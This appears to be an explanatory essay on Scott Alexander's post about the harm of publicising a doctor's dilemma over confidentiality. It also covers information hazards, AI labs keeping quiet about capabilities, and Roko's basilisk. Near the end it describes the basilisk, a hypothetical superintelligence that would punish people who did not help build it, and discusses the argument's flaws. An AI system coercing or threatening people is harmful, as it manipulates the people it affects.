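# "The Virtue of Silence": Scott Alexander on sometimes not saying the thing

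## The doctor's letter and the argument against printing it

*The Virtue of Silence* (2013) is a blog post about how discussing something true in public can do harm. Its writer, Scott Alexander Siskind, is a psychiatrist who publishes as Scott Alexander. At the time, he wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, which Aaronson (2021) mentions in *A grand anticlimax* together with the "rationalist community", a loose network of people who try to reason more carefully about evidence and decisions. The post starts with a doctor's letter to a newspaper about breaking a patient's confidence. Alexander argues that printing the letter hurt medical confidentiality more than the breach would have. He concludes that keeping quiet can be a good act, though it earns no praise and is not a duty. Readers later connected the post to dangerous research and AI, which it does not mention.

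### The letter and the advice

The letter appeared in May 2013 in "The Ethicist", an advice column then written by the essayist Chuck Klosterman in *The New York Times Magazine*. Libresco (2013) quotes it at length in *A terrible consequence of consequentialism*. Years earlier, the doctor had seen a young patient with headaches and promised him that whatever he said "would not leave the room". The patient reluctantly admitted that he had committed a serious crime and that somebody else had taken the blame. The doctor believed him, and the patient's headaches soon went away. The doctor later described the situation to the hospital's lawyer, without specifics. The lawyer saw no obligation to report it, because the patient was not in danger of hurting himself or anyone else, but the doctor still felt like a coward.

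Klosterman thought the doctor's mistake was making the promise. He wrote that nobody should guarantee secrecy if they will keep only the secrets they find tolerable. But he did not think breaking the promise was worse than letting someone go to jail for no valid reason. So he advised the doctor to call the patient back, urge him to confess and help him find a lawyer. If the patient refused, the doctor should tell him that the promise had been wrong and that justice now came first. Klosterman also set aside the Hippocratic oath as the ideals of a man who died around 370 B.C. Marshall (2013) quotes that passage with some indignation in *“The Ethicist” and the Doctor*. According to Libresco, Klosterman admitted that he would be reluctant to follow his own advice.

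He expected vehement disagreement and got it. In *Tough Advice to Swallow from the NYT Ethicist*, Fernandez Lynch (2013), a bioethicist then at Harvard Law School, answered that nobody could ignore the trust that doctors and patients have built up over a long history. Marshall, who writes the blog Ethics Alarms, pointed out that the promise had added nothing to the doctor's duties. The American Medical Association's code already required secrecy except when a patient threatens serious physical harm or when a law or court demands disclosure, and neither exception covers a past crime.

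The blogger Leah Libresco objected for a different reason. She wrote that a promise binds what the speaker will do later, even if they come to regret making it, rather than reporting what they currently intend. In her view, a doctor who cannot accept that should tell patients beforehand. If people feel free to break promises after reconsidering them, anyone who hears "I really mean this promise" can fairly add a silent "right now" to the end.

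Alexander's retelling differs from these sources in a few places, but only one difference matters. In his version the patient himself sent an innocent man to prison, while in the letter the patient committed a crime and another man took the blame, possibly through nothing the patient did. JRM, a commenter under the post who describes himself as a lawyer competent on medical privilege in California criminal cases, stressed this difference. He thought that because the patient had not put the other man in custody, the doctor's role ended with vigorously urging the patient to confess or see a lawyer. He thought the problem would have been harder if the patient had lied under oath to get the man convicted.

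Alexander also leaves out Klosterman's first step, the urging, which makes the advice seem blunter than it was. He credits Libresco with arguing that frightened patients will stop telling doctors about drug use or gay sex. Her first essay comes close to this in only one sentence, where she writes that a doctor promises secrecy so that the patient won't hold back anything the doctor needs to know. The essay is about promises in general, and Douglas Knight, another commenter under the post, read it the same way. Alexander also links to a second essay of hers, which may be where the examples of drug use and gay sex come from.

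### Alexander's argument

Klosterman and Libresco disagreed about whether the doctor should tell. Alexander asks whether anyone should have held that debate in *The New York Times*. His reasoning, set out in steps, is this:

1. The harm in breaking a patient's confidence is that future patients will trust doctors less, and will hide things that matter to their treatment.
2. Their trust falls only if they hear about the breach.
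3. Hardly anybody would hear about it from the court case that followed, whereas thousands of people read the column.
4. Reading that a doctor is seriously considering a breach, and that an ethics columnist approves, does about as much damage as reading that a doctor committed one.

So the column did more harm than the breach could have done, and whether the doctor finally kept the promise hardly mattered by comparison.

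If *N* people hear of something, and their likelihood of telling a doctor the truth falls by an average of *d*, the damage is roughly *N* × *d*. The column was worse than the breach if it did more of this damage. Alexander offers no figures, but he relies on *N* being so much larger for the column that moderate differences in *d* would not change the answer.

If all the harm comes through publicity, a breach that nobody hears about does no harm, and it may free an innocent man. Alexander does not draw this consequence, but his first two steps seem to imply that the doctor should avoid newspapers and go quietly to the police. He plainly does not want this, since he closes the post by promising not to betray such a secret himself unless the law requires it. But a promise to keep secrets even when no one would find out needs some basis other than newspaper readers' reactions, and his first premise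 rules out any other.

### Is lost trust the whole harm?

The American College of Physicians' ethics manual, quoted in ACP's *Substance Use Disorder & the Medical Record*, justifies confidentiality as a way to respect patients' privacy and prevent discrimination against them, as well as to encourage candour. A doctor who secretly reports a patient's confession to the police still fails to respect that patient's privacy. Discover Magazine discusses a published case in which a dying man confessed to murder. The specialists who wrote it up, including a medical ethicist and a lawyer, agreed that telling anyone while he was alive would have been both unethical and illegal. They reasoned, without considering how many people would have heard about it, that a doctor may disclose without consent only to prevent harm, and that a man in his condition was unlikely to kill again.

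Libresco also argues that keeping promises inviolate protects the person who made them, here the doctor, from the temptation to rationalise and from taking pride in being strong enough to make the "hard" choice. Someone who can always think of a way around a promise has lost the ability to make one, whether or not other people still believe their promises.

On her account of promising, the doctor had arguably already broken the promise that nothing would leave the room by describing the confession to a national newspaper. Nobody could identify the patient from the letter, so it probably did him no harm, but the promise had no exception for anonymous retellings. Alexander could have used this as a reason against writing the letter, and it holds no matter how many people read the letter.

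His argument still works if he narrows the first premise to the claim that lost trust is *one* harm of a breach. The conclusion would then be that the column did more damage *to trust* than the breach could have, which is still a striking claim. But it would no longer follow that the doctor's final decision was of minuscule importance, because the patient would care about it very much.

### Would anyone have heard?

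Several commenters thought Alexander was wrong about the court case. Deiseach expected a defence lawyer to make much of the broken confidence. Local television would pick it up, then perhaps a few national papers looking for opinion pieces, until much of the public had some idea that "this doctor went to the cops about a patient". JRM agreed that such a case easily becomes a *cause célèbre*. Alexander replied that he didn't think he had ever heard of a medical confidentiality case on the national news, and asked whether anyone else had.

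Commenters gave him two examples. One was Susan Forward, a California therapist who, the commenter said, had her licence suspended for disclosures about Nicole Brown Simpson after Simpson's murder. A commenter recalled the other without names, but it fits the case of Alton Logan, who spent 26 years in prison after a jury convicted him of a killing at a Chicago McDonald's. *I Served 26 Years for Murder Even Though the Killer Confessed* (Logan, 2017) recounts that Andrew Wilson had admitted the murder to his own lawyers, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz. Attorney-client privilege required them to keep the secret. Wilson agreed that they could disclose it only after his death, and they came forward when he died. *26-Year Secret Kept Innocent Man In Prison* (CBS News, 2008) covered the story on national television.

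The Logan case counts against Alexander in one respect. According to the Innocence Project's *Illinois man released after attorneys reveal another man’s confession*, a sworn affidavit bearing the lawyers' names prompted the release. It is hard to see how a doctor could get a convicted man out of prison more quietly. The breaches that do some good are the most likely to make the news, which narrows the gap between their audience and the column's.

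In other respects the case is less help to his critics. What made it news was that the lawyers had *kept* the secret, and viewers who took anything from it about lawyers may have concluded that they can be trusted to a frightening degree. Kunz also told CBS that other attorneys might be holding similar secrets, and by their nature those never reach a news desk. The same selection spoils Alexander's appeal to his own memory. That he could not recall a medical case may mean that breaches stay quiet, or that doctors seldom commit them, or that they seldom hear anything worth the trouble. (One commenter asked him simply whether there had been such a case to report.)

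Alexander was right about the column's reach and, if anything, too cautious. Within weeks it had spread well beyond the magazine's readers. Medical Economics (2013), a trade publication for physicians, put it at the top of a weekly round-up, under the question of whether to keep confidentiality or free an innocent man. Fernandez Lynch, Marshall, Libresco and Alexander also passed it on. But much of this wider audience was doctors and ethicists, and the harm Alexander fears happens only if a nervous patient hears about the column.

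### What does a reader learn from a doctor's doubts?

I think most readers of the letter would agree that the step from "a doctor considered it" to "patients will trust doctors less" is the weakest of the four, because the letter on its own is rather reassuring.

The letter describes a doctor who learned of a serious crime, suffered over it for years, and told no one who could act on it. It also includes a hospital lawyer's opinion that the law did not require anyone to report the crime. A patient who had assumed that doctors pass such things to the police would trust them more after reading it. In the comments under the post, Douglas Knight suspected that the doctor wrote the letter to publicise that doctors keep secrets even in hard cases, and badly misjudged how Klosterman would answer. If so, the damage came from Klosterman's advice, and a different columnist could have printed the same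 letter and strengthened trust in confidentiality.

Patients also seem to tolerate exceptions they know about. A commenter arguing with Marshall observed that almost everyone knows a doctor may warn the target of a credible threat, yet people still believe in medical confidentiality.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of an office visit in which the physician promised unconditional confidentiality, promised confidentiality with conditions, or did not mention it. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 46.5% of students who heard either kind of assurance said they were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health,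 compared with 39% of those who heard none. They were also more willing to seek care in future, by 67% to 53%.

The comparison between the two kinds of assurance bears most directly on Alexander's argument. Of the students who heard the unconditional promise, 72% would return to that physician, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional one. No doctor in the recordings broke a confidence or considered breaking one, so hearing that the rule had limits was enough to lower the share by ten percentage points. This is roughly the effect his fourth step requires.

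But the students who heard nothing about confidentiality were the least willing to return, at 53%. A frank statement of the limits apparently worked better than not mentioning confidentiality, though a simple test of those two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Ford and colleagues called for research into wording that would explain the limits without putting adolescents off.

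Other research on young patients also suggests that confidentiality matters. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 Massachusetts high school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and a quarter would forgo care in some situations for fear of their parents finding out. *A Matter of Trust* (2024), a review of research on minors with mental disorders, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make them more willing to talk. These findings support the first premise, that patients hold back when they doubt a doctor's discretion, but they are weaker support for the fourth. These are teenagers, worried mostly about their parents, and in the trial they heard a physician speak and then reported what they would do. An adult who reads about somebody else's doctor may forget it by the next appointment.

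### A rule that only the doctors know they can break

In April 2022, a reader who had discussed *The Virtue of Silence* at a local meetup posted a rebuttal on LessWrong, a forum that hosts a copy of the essay. The reader argued that even if the column did reduce patients' trust, they might have been better off without that trust.

The reader grants Alexander that patients react to what they hear, and that a doctor's public doubts may frighten them as much as a breach. But someone who already believed that doctors may break confidence in extreme cases would learn little from a debate about whether this case was extreme enough. The patients who lose trust must have thought the rule had no exceptions. The doctor who wrote the letter evidently thought otherwise, and only the doctor knows that they disagree. The patient confesses because he believes he is safe, and may go to prison for it. Silence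 would leave him unaware of that risk.

Most people sympathise with the innocent prisoner, so this is easy to dismiss. The reader therefore changes the crime, imagining a man in a country where gay sex is a capital offence, whose doctor could treat his symptoms better knowing whom he sleeps with. If *B* is what the better treatment is worth to him, *L* is what he loses if the doctor reports him, and *p* is the chance of a report, he should tell the truth only if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. If his life is worth ten thousand times as much to him as the better treatment, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report is ten times too high for him to tell. If he believes the rule is absolute, he will set *p* at zero and always tell. A newspaper letter in which a doctor wonders whether to report such a patient would destroy some of that trust, and might save his life.

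This example is uncomfortable for Alexander, who imagines the column leading a patient not to mention gay sex and drugs. He counts that caution as a loss, but it is one only if the doctor would have kept quiet.

The rebuttal overreaches in one place, because the column can affect even patients who don't believe confidentiality is absolute. Someone who put the risk of a breach at one in a thousand might raise that estimate to one in a hundred after reading Klosterman. If the true figure was one in a thousand all along, that reader is now worse informed and will hide things for no good reason. One vivid story in a national magazine could well have this effect. The disagreement therefore depends on whether patients tend to underestimate or overestimate how often doctors break confidentiality, and neither writer provides that information.

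One commenter under the rebuttal argued that doctors could debate the rule publicly without losing trust if they discussed changing it rather than breaking it informally. Talk of breaking the rule weakens it because nobody can tell any longer how far doctors comply, whereas everyone can rely on the present rule until a new one takes effect. The doctor could have written to the newspaper to ask whether the law should let physicians speak up for a wrongly convicted man. According to a commenter under Alexander's post, Canada has a similar rule for lawyers. Where there is a genuine risk of a wrongful conviction, a court can admit a privileged confession and even order the lawyer to hand it over, and clients can know this before they confess. The commenter on the rebuttal made one exception, saying that if doctors already break the rule often and the public doesn't know, someone should say so.

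This seems the best of the replies, and the doctor would have to do little more than word the letter differently. It helps the man in prison less, because he would have to wait for the legislation.

Another commenter defended the illusion. On this view, most people follow custom rather than reason about consequences case by case. Treating a rule as absolute is a polite social fiction that lets them trust that exceptions are rare, and that anyone who makes one will hesitate first and probably suffer for it afterwards. The rebuttal's author liked the phrase "polite social fiction" but distrusted the policy of protecting such fictions through silence. Germans, for example, say that the police are "your friend and helper", which is useful because people who believe it report crimes, but it would be dangerous to forbid discussion of police misconduct in order to protect the saying.

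Another commenter proposed punishing people who break the rule even when they have good reasons. Marshall and his critic had come close to the same idea in 2013. The critic wanted the doctor to go to the police and then submit to the state medical board. Marshall agreed that a professional should be willing to give up the licence in an extreme case, but warned that boards are reluctant to punish a breach severely when the public applauds it. If he is right, the rule protects patients less than it appears to on paper, even if no doctor writes to a newspaper.

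## Why silence earns no praise, and why Alexander does not make it a duty

In *The Virtue of Silence*, Alexander says silence is a hard virtue because nobody else can see it. People usually praise someone who is generous or brave. Those who disagree with that person's morals may attack instead, but he observes that attacks from sufficiently horrible people can be as gratifying as praise. If the doctor had decided not to write to the newspaper, nobody would have known about the decision, so it would have drawn neither praise nor attacks.

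A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Virtue of Silence* objected that anyone who does the right thing for praise is doing it for the wrong reason. That may be true, but Alexander's claim is about motivation. Most people do more of what others notice, so if silence sometimes prevents harm and nobody notices it, people will probably stay silent too rarely.

The only silent person Alexander names is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the rationalist community. Yudkowsky had spent a couple of decades promoting ideas that almost everyone else thought were crackpot, and had never called himself brave for it. Alexander had read nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote for several years, but didn't notice this until Yudkowsky mentioned it in a comment, so he praised Yudkowsky's silence only after Yudkowsky had broken it.

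Alexander says he cut about five much better examples because giving them would have gone against what he was recommending. This is consistent, but readers have to take his strongest evidence on trust.

Vanzetti, a commenter under the post, thought people could practise silence "very loudly". A blogger can announce that they planned to write about a controversy but refrained because everyone was making too much of it. Readers who are sick of the subject will be grateful. This works when the subject is merely tiresome, but the doctor could hardly have publicly announced a decision not to discuss whether to report a patient.

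Silence can also attract blame, which Alexander overlooks. Douglas Knight pointed out that it is easy to accuse quiet people of ignoring an issue when they may disagree about it. He quoted Alexander's own complaint that "both sides are ignoring" the question of whether to hold the debate in a newspaper. Klosterman or Libresco may have thought of that question and chosen not to raise it.

### The person who didn't write about Elevatorgate

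Elevatorgate was a quarrel among atheist and sceptic bloggers in 2011, after the blogger Rebecca Watson described a man propositioning her in a hotel elevator late at night and asked men not to do that. Alexander recalls that nearly everyone who wrote about it complained that the blogosphere was making a big deal of it, and so made it bigger. He compares them to drivers who complain about traffic without noticing that they are part of it. He says that someone somewhere wanted to write about Elevatorgate, thought about it and decided not to, and that this person deserves the thanks of "a grateful Internet".

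One such person replied in the comments and refused the thanks. Cornelioid had very much wanted to say something at the time, but kept quiet on realising how little they knew about Watson, modern feminism or how sexism works in everyday life. From the flood of posts that followed, they learned that the issue mattered to many people and had been brewing for years. Most of those involved could not agree on a reliable source, so Cornelioid had to read the polemics and rebuttals to find out who was talking nonsense. Afterwards, they found few claims as absurd as the one that people should have talked about it less.

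Cornelioid kept quiet out of ignorance, which is a good reason, but not the restraint Alexander was praising. And if a newcomer could learn so much from the argument, well-informed bloggers may have made it worse by staying out. On Alexander's account, publicity in the doctor's case did almost nothing but harm. The harm from Elevatorgate was mostly tedium and bad feeling, and some readers learned from it.

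### Why Alexander doesn't propose a rule

Alexander does not propose a moral law against publicising information that could have bad consequences, because he expects such a law to backfire.

Demands for silence tend to make people angry and draw attention to whatever they were supposed to hide. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Alexander's example is Everybody Draw Mohammed Day, a 2010 protest in which people drew the prophet because others had demanded that nobody do so.

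A ban on mentioning X also tends to spread, because complaining about the ban mentions X indirectly. People then have to stop complaining about the ban, and then stop complaining about that restriction too. Alexander jokes that they climb so many levels that they collapse from lack of oxygen and Sherpas have to rescue them. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the climb might help, since each level is further from the original subject and harder to understand. Meanwhile, people can win easy approval from an audience by telling others what they shouldn't discuss or by defending free speech, but a person who stays silent has no audience.

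These are good reasons not to police other people's speech, but they don't show that harmful speech is blameless. If people applied a rule of silence only to themselves, it would anger nobody and create no public ban to defy. So someone might be wrong to speak even though telling them so would make matters worse.

### What "supererogatory" settles

Alexander suggests that silence may be supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. Giving a kidney to a stranger is a standard example. He thinks that yelling at people who discuss breaches of confidentiality would only put a story about silenced discussion on the front page of *The New York Times*. He compares worrying about mentioning the subject to friends, or in a blog post like his own, to Jains sweeping the ground in front of them to avoid crushing insects. But he adds that someone who is really concerned and wants to be a great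 person should think a bit before writing to a national newspaper.

The doctor therefore did no wrong by writing, and neither did Alexander by publishing his post, though he cheerfully admits that it goes against the virtue it recommends.

Treating silence as optional fits badly with his argument about the column. If a breach is wrong because it destroys trust, and the column destroyed more trust than the breach did, it is odd that avoiding the greater loss should be optional. He could reply that a doctor owes secrecy to a patient but not to newspaper readers, but then a breach is wrong for some reason besides lost trust.

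Alexander also doesn't say where silence stops being optional. A national magazine reaches far more people than a conversation with friends. Most people would say that a reporter has a *duty* not to print the address of a witness in hiding, however much readers would like to know it. There must be some point between that case and the doctor's letter at which thinking a bit is no longer enough, and it presumably depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, and what good the speech might do.

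Motivation is also a problem. People who do more than duty requires can usually expect some admiration. But if silence is both optional and invisible, nobody blames people for speaking or thanks them for staying quiet, so their only motive for staying quiet is conscience. Another commenter, Oligopsony, asked whether people might already practise the virtue widely, and how anyone would know.

### Having a good enough reason to speak

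The commenter orthonormal proposed a middle position between forbidding speech and treating silence as purely optional. "Talking is not a free action where ethics are concerned," orthonormal wrote. When discussing a subject has notable effects on people, speakers don't have to stay silent, but they need a better reason than wanting to say something or gain social points. The proposal covers secrets, offensive speech and subjects that some readers find distressing.

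This is more workable than a ban, because people usually have some idea of why they want to post something. It would catch many of the bloggers who annoyed Alexander, but probably not the doctor, who wanted advice about an innocent man in prison. People are also good at finding respectable reasons for what they already want to say.

orthonormal suggested telling those who fall short that they are right about X, but that saying it made the world worse. Conceding the point is important because otherwise anyone could use this reply against any claim they disliked. In public, the reply is still a mild version of the policing Alexander worries about. A private message would avoid this. Elsewhere in the thread, when Oligopsony posted a speculation and invited Alexander to delete it if it was dangerous, orthonormal answered that someone who took that danger seriously would have emailed Alexander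 instead.

Another commenter, roystgnr, objected to the whole idea, half in jest calling a system of ethics that people cannot openly discuss "almost by definition indefensible". The more practical objection was that doing much good requires other people's help, and they will be wary of someone whose stated motives and calculations they have reason to doubt. A person who stays silent for the greater good today may deceive them for the greater good tomorrow. Silence also wastes useful arguments, which take no more effort to share with a thousand readers than with one.

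Alexander partly answers this by publishing his policy. Readers know that he sometimes withholds things, and roughly why, and they can argue with him about it. But they can't check his particular decisions, which breeds suspicion, and readers who expect well-meant silences will sometimes see one where there is none. In the same thread, Scott F guessed that some philosophers argue about runaway trolleys because a more realistic example, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy traveller and save five patients with the organs, would damage trust in medicine. But philosophers have discussed the surgeon example in print for decades.

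### Silence out of fear

People often keep quiet to protect themselves, as Alexander discusses in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017). Andrey Kolmogorov was a Soviet mathematician who said whatever the authorities wanted about politics and pursued the truth in everything else. He gained enough standing to protect other scientists, including Jewish colleagues. Scott Aaronson had called this strategy the "Kolmogorov option".

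Alexander doesn't oppose staying silent, but he worries about people with less political sense. He imagines governments and universities everywhere insisting that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on this, but going along with it still does harm, because nobody can admit that the doctrine is a pretence. It has to be presented as a discovery, so curious people think it is open to correction and try to correct it. The authorities punish them, and then the teachers who trained them to ask questions. The top jobs go to physicists who will say on camera that sound can travel faster than light.

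Alexander argues that keeping quiet would be harmless only if everyone knew the doctrine was false and knew that everyone else knew, in which case it would no longer be an orthodoxy. So he also wants people like Kolmogorov to build a "whisper network" to tell vulnerable thinkers privately that they may be right and that saying so is dangerous.

The doctor's silence would have protected other people, while Kolmogorov's protected himself and a circle around him but left outsiders to get into trouble. In both cases, a newcomer who doesn't know that others are deliberately avoiding a subject may innocently bring it up, and it is hard to warn them without bringing it up first.

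Fear also makes silence hard to interpret. In *Silence and Objecting*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2018) asks what we may infer when others don't object to a claim. She argues that the main existing account, which treats conversation as cooperative, describes an ideal world rather than the actual one, especially for systematically marginalised people. If some people risk far more than others by objecting, their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

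*speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, is about people who depend on a funder and are afraid to publish their criticisms of it. The post argues that they overestimate how much speaking would hurt them and underestimate how much silence damages the community's knowledge. It argues that even in the worst case, they should speak and accept the consequences.

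### Silence as an excuse

People who are afraid can easily describe their silence as strategy. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says that "strategic silence" is "just silence" unless someone has an explicit plan for how and when they will speak out, and explicit reasons why the plan requires silence now.

The test suits people who say they are saving their influence for later. Bagiński and Buteau write about people who join AI companies hoping to make the technology safer, but who think the race between those companies is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment. They argue that these employees should say so publicly and support a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They accept that employees may choose milder words to keep their political capital. *A case for courage, when speaking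 of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests were encouraged to speak their minds but said little more than that future AIs might help Iranians with nuclear material.

Turner's test would be unfair to the doctor who never writes to the newspaper. The letter would do the same harm next year, so the doctor doesn't need a date for speaking, only a clear idea of the harm and some willingness to reconsider if it turns out to be imaginary.

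### Praising DeepMind for keeping quiet

Silence usually goes unpraised, but Nate Soares tried to give it some credit on 1 April 2023. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, he wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind had led the hype about AGI from about 2013 to 2016 and had since gone quieter, probably on purpose. For example, it could have publicized AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft II, much more. Soares expected an AI arms race to kill everyone, so he was grateful that DeepMind had avoided attracting attention and investment to the field, even though this had probably weakened its own position. He did not endorse DeepMind's work in general, and thought it should stop making AI more capable until researchers understood how to make it safe.

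A commenter suggested that LessWrong might need a "virtue of silence" tag, and another user made one. The tag's page quotes Alexander's paragraph about praise, then leaves a space for all the posts that people "(wisely)" did not write. It lists two posts, Alexander's and Soares's.

Other commenters had less flattering explanations of DeepMind's quiet. One was certain the company didn't brag about AlphaStar because the program hadn't quite succeeded. AlphaStar never played an official series against the world's best player, and strong players could beat it once they got used to it. Another commenter thought DeepMind had concentrated on specialised research while OpenAI was building a hugely successful consumer product. Someone else thought DeepMind was silent because it had failed. There were also doubts about whether DeepMind had been quiet at all, given the excitement over its protein-folding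 program AlphaFold and other systems.

Some evidence supported Soares. According to one commenter, DeepMind surpassed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 within the year it came out, then kept quiet about it for another year. Another commenter, discussing AlphaStar, argued that if DeepMind was trying to reduce hype, it might have advertised bigger results less. A muted announcement could therefore mean either a disappointing result or an alarming one.

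An example with invented numbers shows why this makes silence hard to reward. Suppose that, of 100 AI labs, 20 have an impressive result and hide it, 30 have one and advertise it, and 50 have nothing to show. An outsider who sees that a lab is quiet can rule out the 30 that advertise, so the chance that it is hiding a result rises from 20% to 20 out of 70, or about 29%. But the outsider can't tell the labs hiding a result from those with nothing, which still outnumber them five to two. Praise for every quiet lab would go mostly to those with nothing to show, and would give them a reason to call their failures restraint.

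In *Virtue signaling is sometimes the best or the only metric we have*, Elmore defends displays of virtue that require sacrifice, because they are evidence of character. DeepMind may have given up a great deal by staying quiet, but only someone who knew what it could have announced could tell. A lab could make its restraint easier to judge by promising it in advance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that harm the sender if they fail to follow through. A public promise to withhold certain results would qualify if outsiders could find out whether the lab kept it.

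A lab can also announce what it is withholding. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose cybersecurity abilities it considered too dangerous for broad release. The account made it clear that Anthropic had something to show. But its rivals also learned that such a model was possible, which silence might have kept from them for a while.

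One commenter under Soares's post didn't want more silence from DeepMind because they were nervous about being "blindsided by something extremely capable" whose properties a company had quietly settled by itself. This is the same worry about trust that roystgnr raised, but with much more at stake than a blogger's unpublished examples.

A little evidence suggests that quiet would help. For its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how changes to the launch would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that companies would race each other, let safety standards slip and bring powerful AI sooner. The forecasters expected that delaying the launch another six months would reduce this risk, and that a quieter communications strategy than the one for GPT-3 would too. OpenAI gave no figures for either effect and called its forecasting approach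 experimental, so this is modest support for Soares.

OpenAI added that, judging by its recent launches, quiet communications have only a limited effect when a product gives people new, easy-to-use abilities. A commenter under Soares's post made much the same point about ChatGPT, which launched with little more than a blog post and a nice interface but excited people because it was useful.

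## Information hazards and arguments that may do harm by spreading

In *Information Hazards*, published two years before Alexander's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the kind of harm the post describes. An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom divides these risks into about thirty types, first by how the information travels and then by the damage it does.

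In Bostrom's terms, a *data hazard* comes from precise details that someone could use, such as a deadly pathogen's genetic sequence or the plans for a hydrogen bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable physicist who hears that a fission reaction could make a bomb may work out the rest, and a successful test shows everyone that it can be done. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information, even if it is already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If a country talks mostly about defending itself against viral attacks, they may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon.

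The doctor's letter is an idea hazard for readers who thought doctors never break a confidence, because it reveals that they might. It is at most an attention hazard for those who already knew this, though it could still make them more guarded by reminding them of the possibility, perhaps just before an appointment. The letter contains no dangerous data, since nobody could identify the patient from it.

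The letter fits best under the kind of damage called *norm hazard*. Some norms work only because many people expect each other to follow them. In Bostrom's example, honest people do well where most others are honest and lose out where they aren't, so true news about corruption can produce more of it. He adds that even questioning a norm might weaken it, which is close to Alexander's complaint about the column.

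Bostrom also mentions a case much like the doctor's dilemma. A criminal is harmed when the police find out where he is, but this can be a good thing, so Bostrom counts it as a hazard only from the criminal's point of view. Whether telling the police about the patient would be an information hazard therefore depends on whether telling them would be right, and Klosterman and Libresco disagreed about that.

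### A kind of risk and a trait of character

Bostrom describes a kind of risk, while Alexander describes a character trait, and a person with that trait can still misjudge the risk. Bostrom doesn't say when people should stay silent. He sets aside how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information, and he thinks people committed to the truth should investigate harmful knowledge and report openly on what they find. But he notices the temptation that interests Alexander. Someone who has a good idea while thinking about a danger will want to share it, and may create a hazard by doing so.

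Bostrom's definition also covers only true information. It is true that a columnist advised the doctor to break the promise, but the advice was an opinion. Most posts about Elevatorgate were opinions too, and Alexander complained that there were so many of them. Some might fit Bostrom's category for information that distracts people from what they would rather think about. But Alexander would thank the blogger who stayed out of the quarrel even if the unwritten post would have been false, or harmless on its own.

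### Harm to the hearer and harm to everyone

People often shorten the term to "infohazard", and some use it only for information that harms whoever learns it. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, calls this a misuse. Bostrom's definition includes such information, like a spoiler that ruins a film for the person who hears it, but it also covers information that harms other people. A pathogen's genetic sequence, for example, could lead to the deaths of people who never knew it existed. The post argues that the concept matters most for dangers like this.

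The confusion is understandable because the definition doesn't specify who suffers the harm. There is also no established term for information that harms only the person who knows it, for which the post recommends "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard". It suggests saying "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise "information hazard" could cover all of biology.

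The two senses call for different precautions. A spoiler warning works because the people at risk can stop reading, but a warning on a pathogen sequence protects nobody and may attract the readers who most want the sequence. In Alexander's account, the doctor's letter mainly harms patients who hear about it, hide something from their doctors and get worse treatment. A warning would hardly have helped them, because they would have learned from it that there was some reason to worry about confidentiality.

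### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed infohazard is an argument that endangers only people who have heard it. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. The threat would push people to help now, but only if they knew about it. The argument later became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills by looking at its victims.

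Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied angrily in the comments. According to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, he called Roko an idiot and told him not to think in detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He then deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years.

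*Roko's basilisk*, a page on LessWrong's own wiki, says that the ban backfired because other websites began writing about the forbidden topic. RationalWiki's page of the same name says that people commonly called the topic "the Forbidden Post" in the following months. The present name dates from early 2011 but became a popular search only in late 2012. A LessWrong user answering *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022) blamed RationalWiki's high position in Google results. Anyone who looked up LessWrong found the story there, and journalists who wrote about the site repeated it. By June 2013, commenters under *The Virtue of Silence* were using "basilisk" as an ordinary word for a dangerous idea.

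Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. It had seemed to him close to other ideas that might be hazardous, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading such ideas. In *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion, users gave him credit for admitting that the deletion was a mistake. One thought Roko's post should have been a "teaching moment". Another complained that the site's official position was hard to find among the comments.

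The argument has serious problems. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing people cannot change whether they helped to build it. The argument therefore relies on unusual decision theories, in which agents can influence each other by predicting each other's reasoning. LessWrong's wiki accepts that some agents could make and keep such threats, but says that this would take a lot of shared information and trust, which people and a future AI don't appear to have. Alexander jokes about the same theories in his post, saying that a doctor's decision might in principle reveal something to beings who know the doctor's source code, but that most doctors don't publish theirs.

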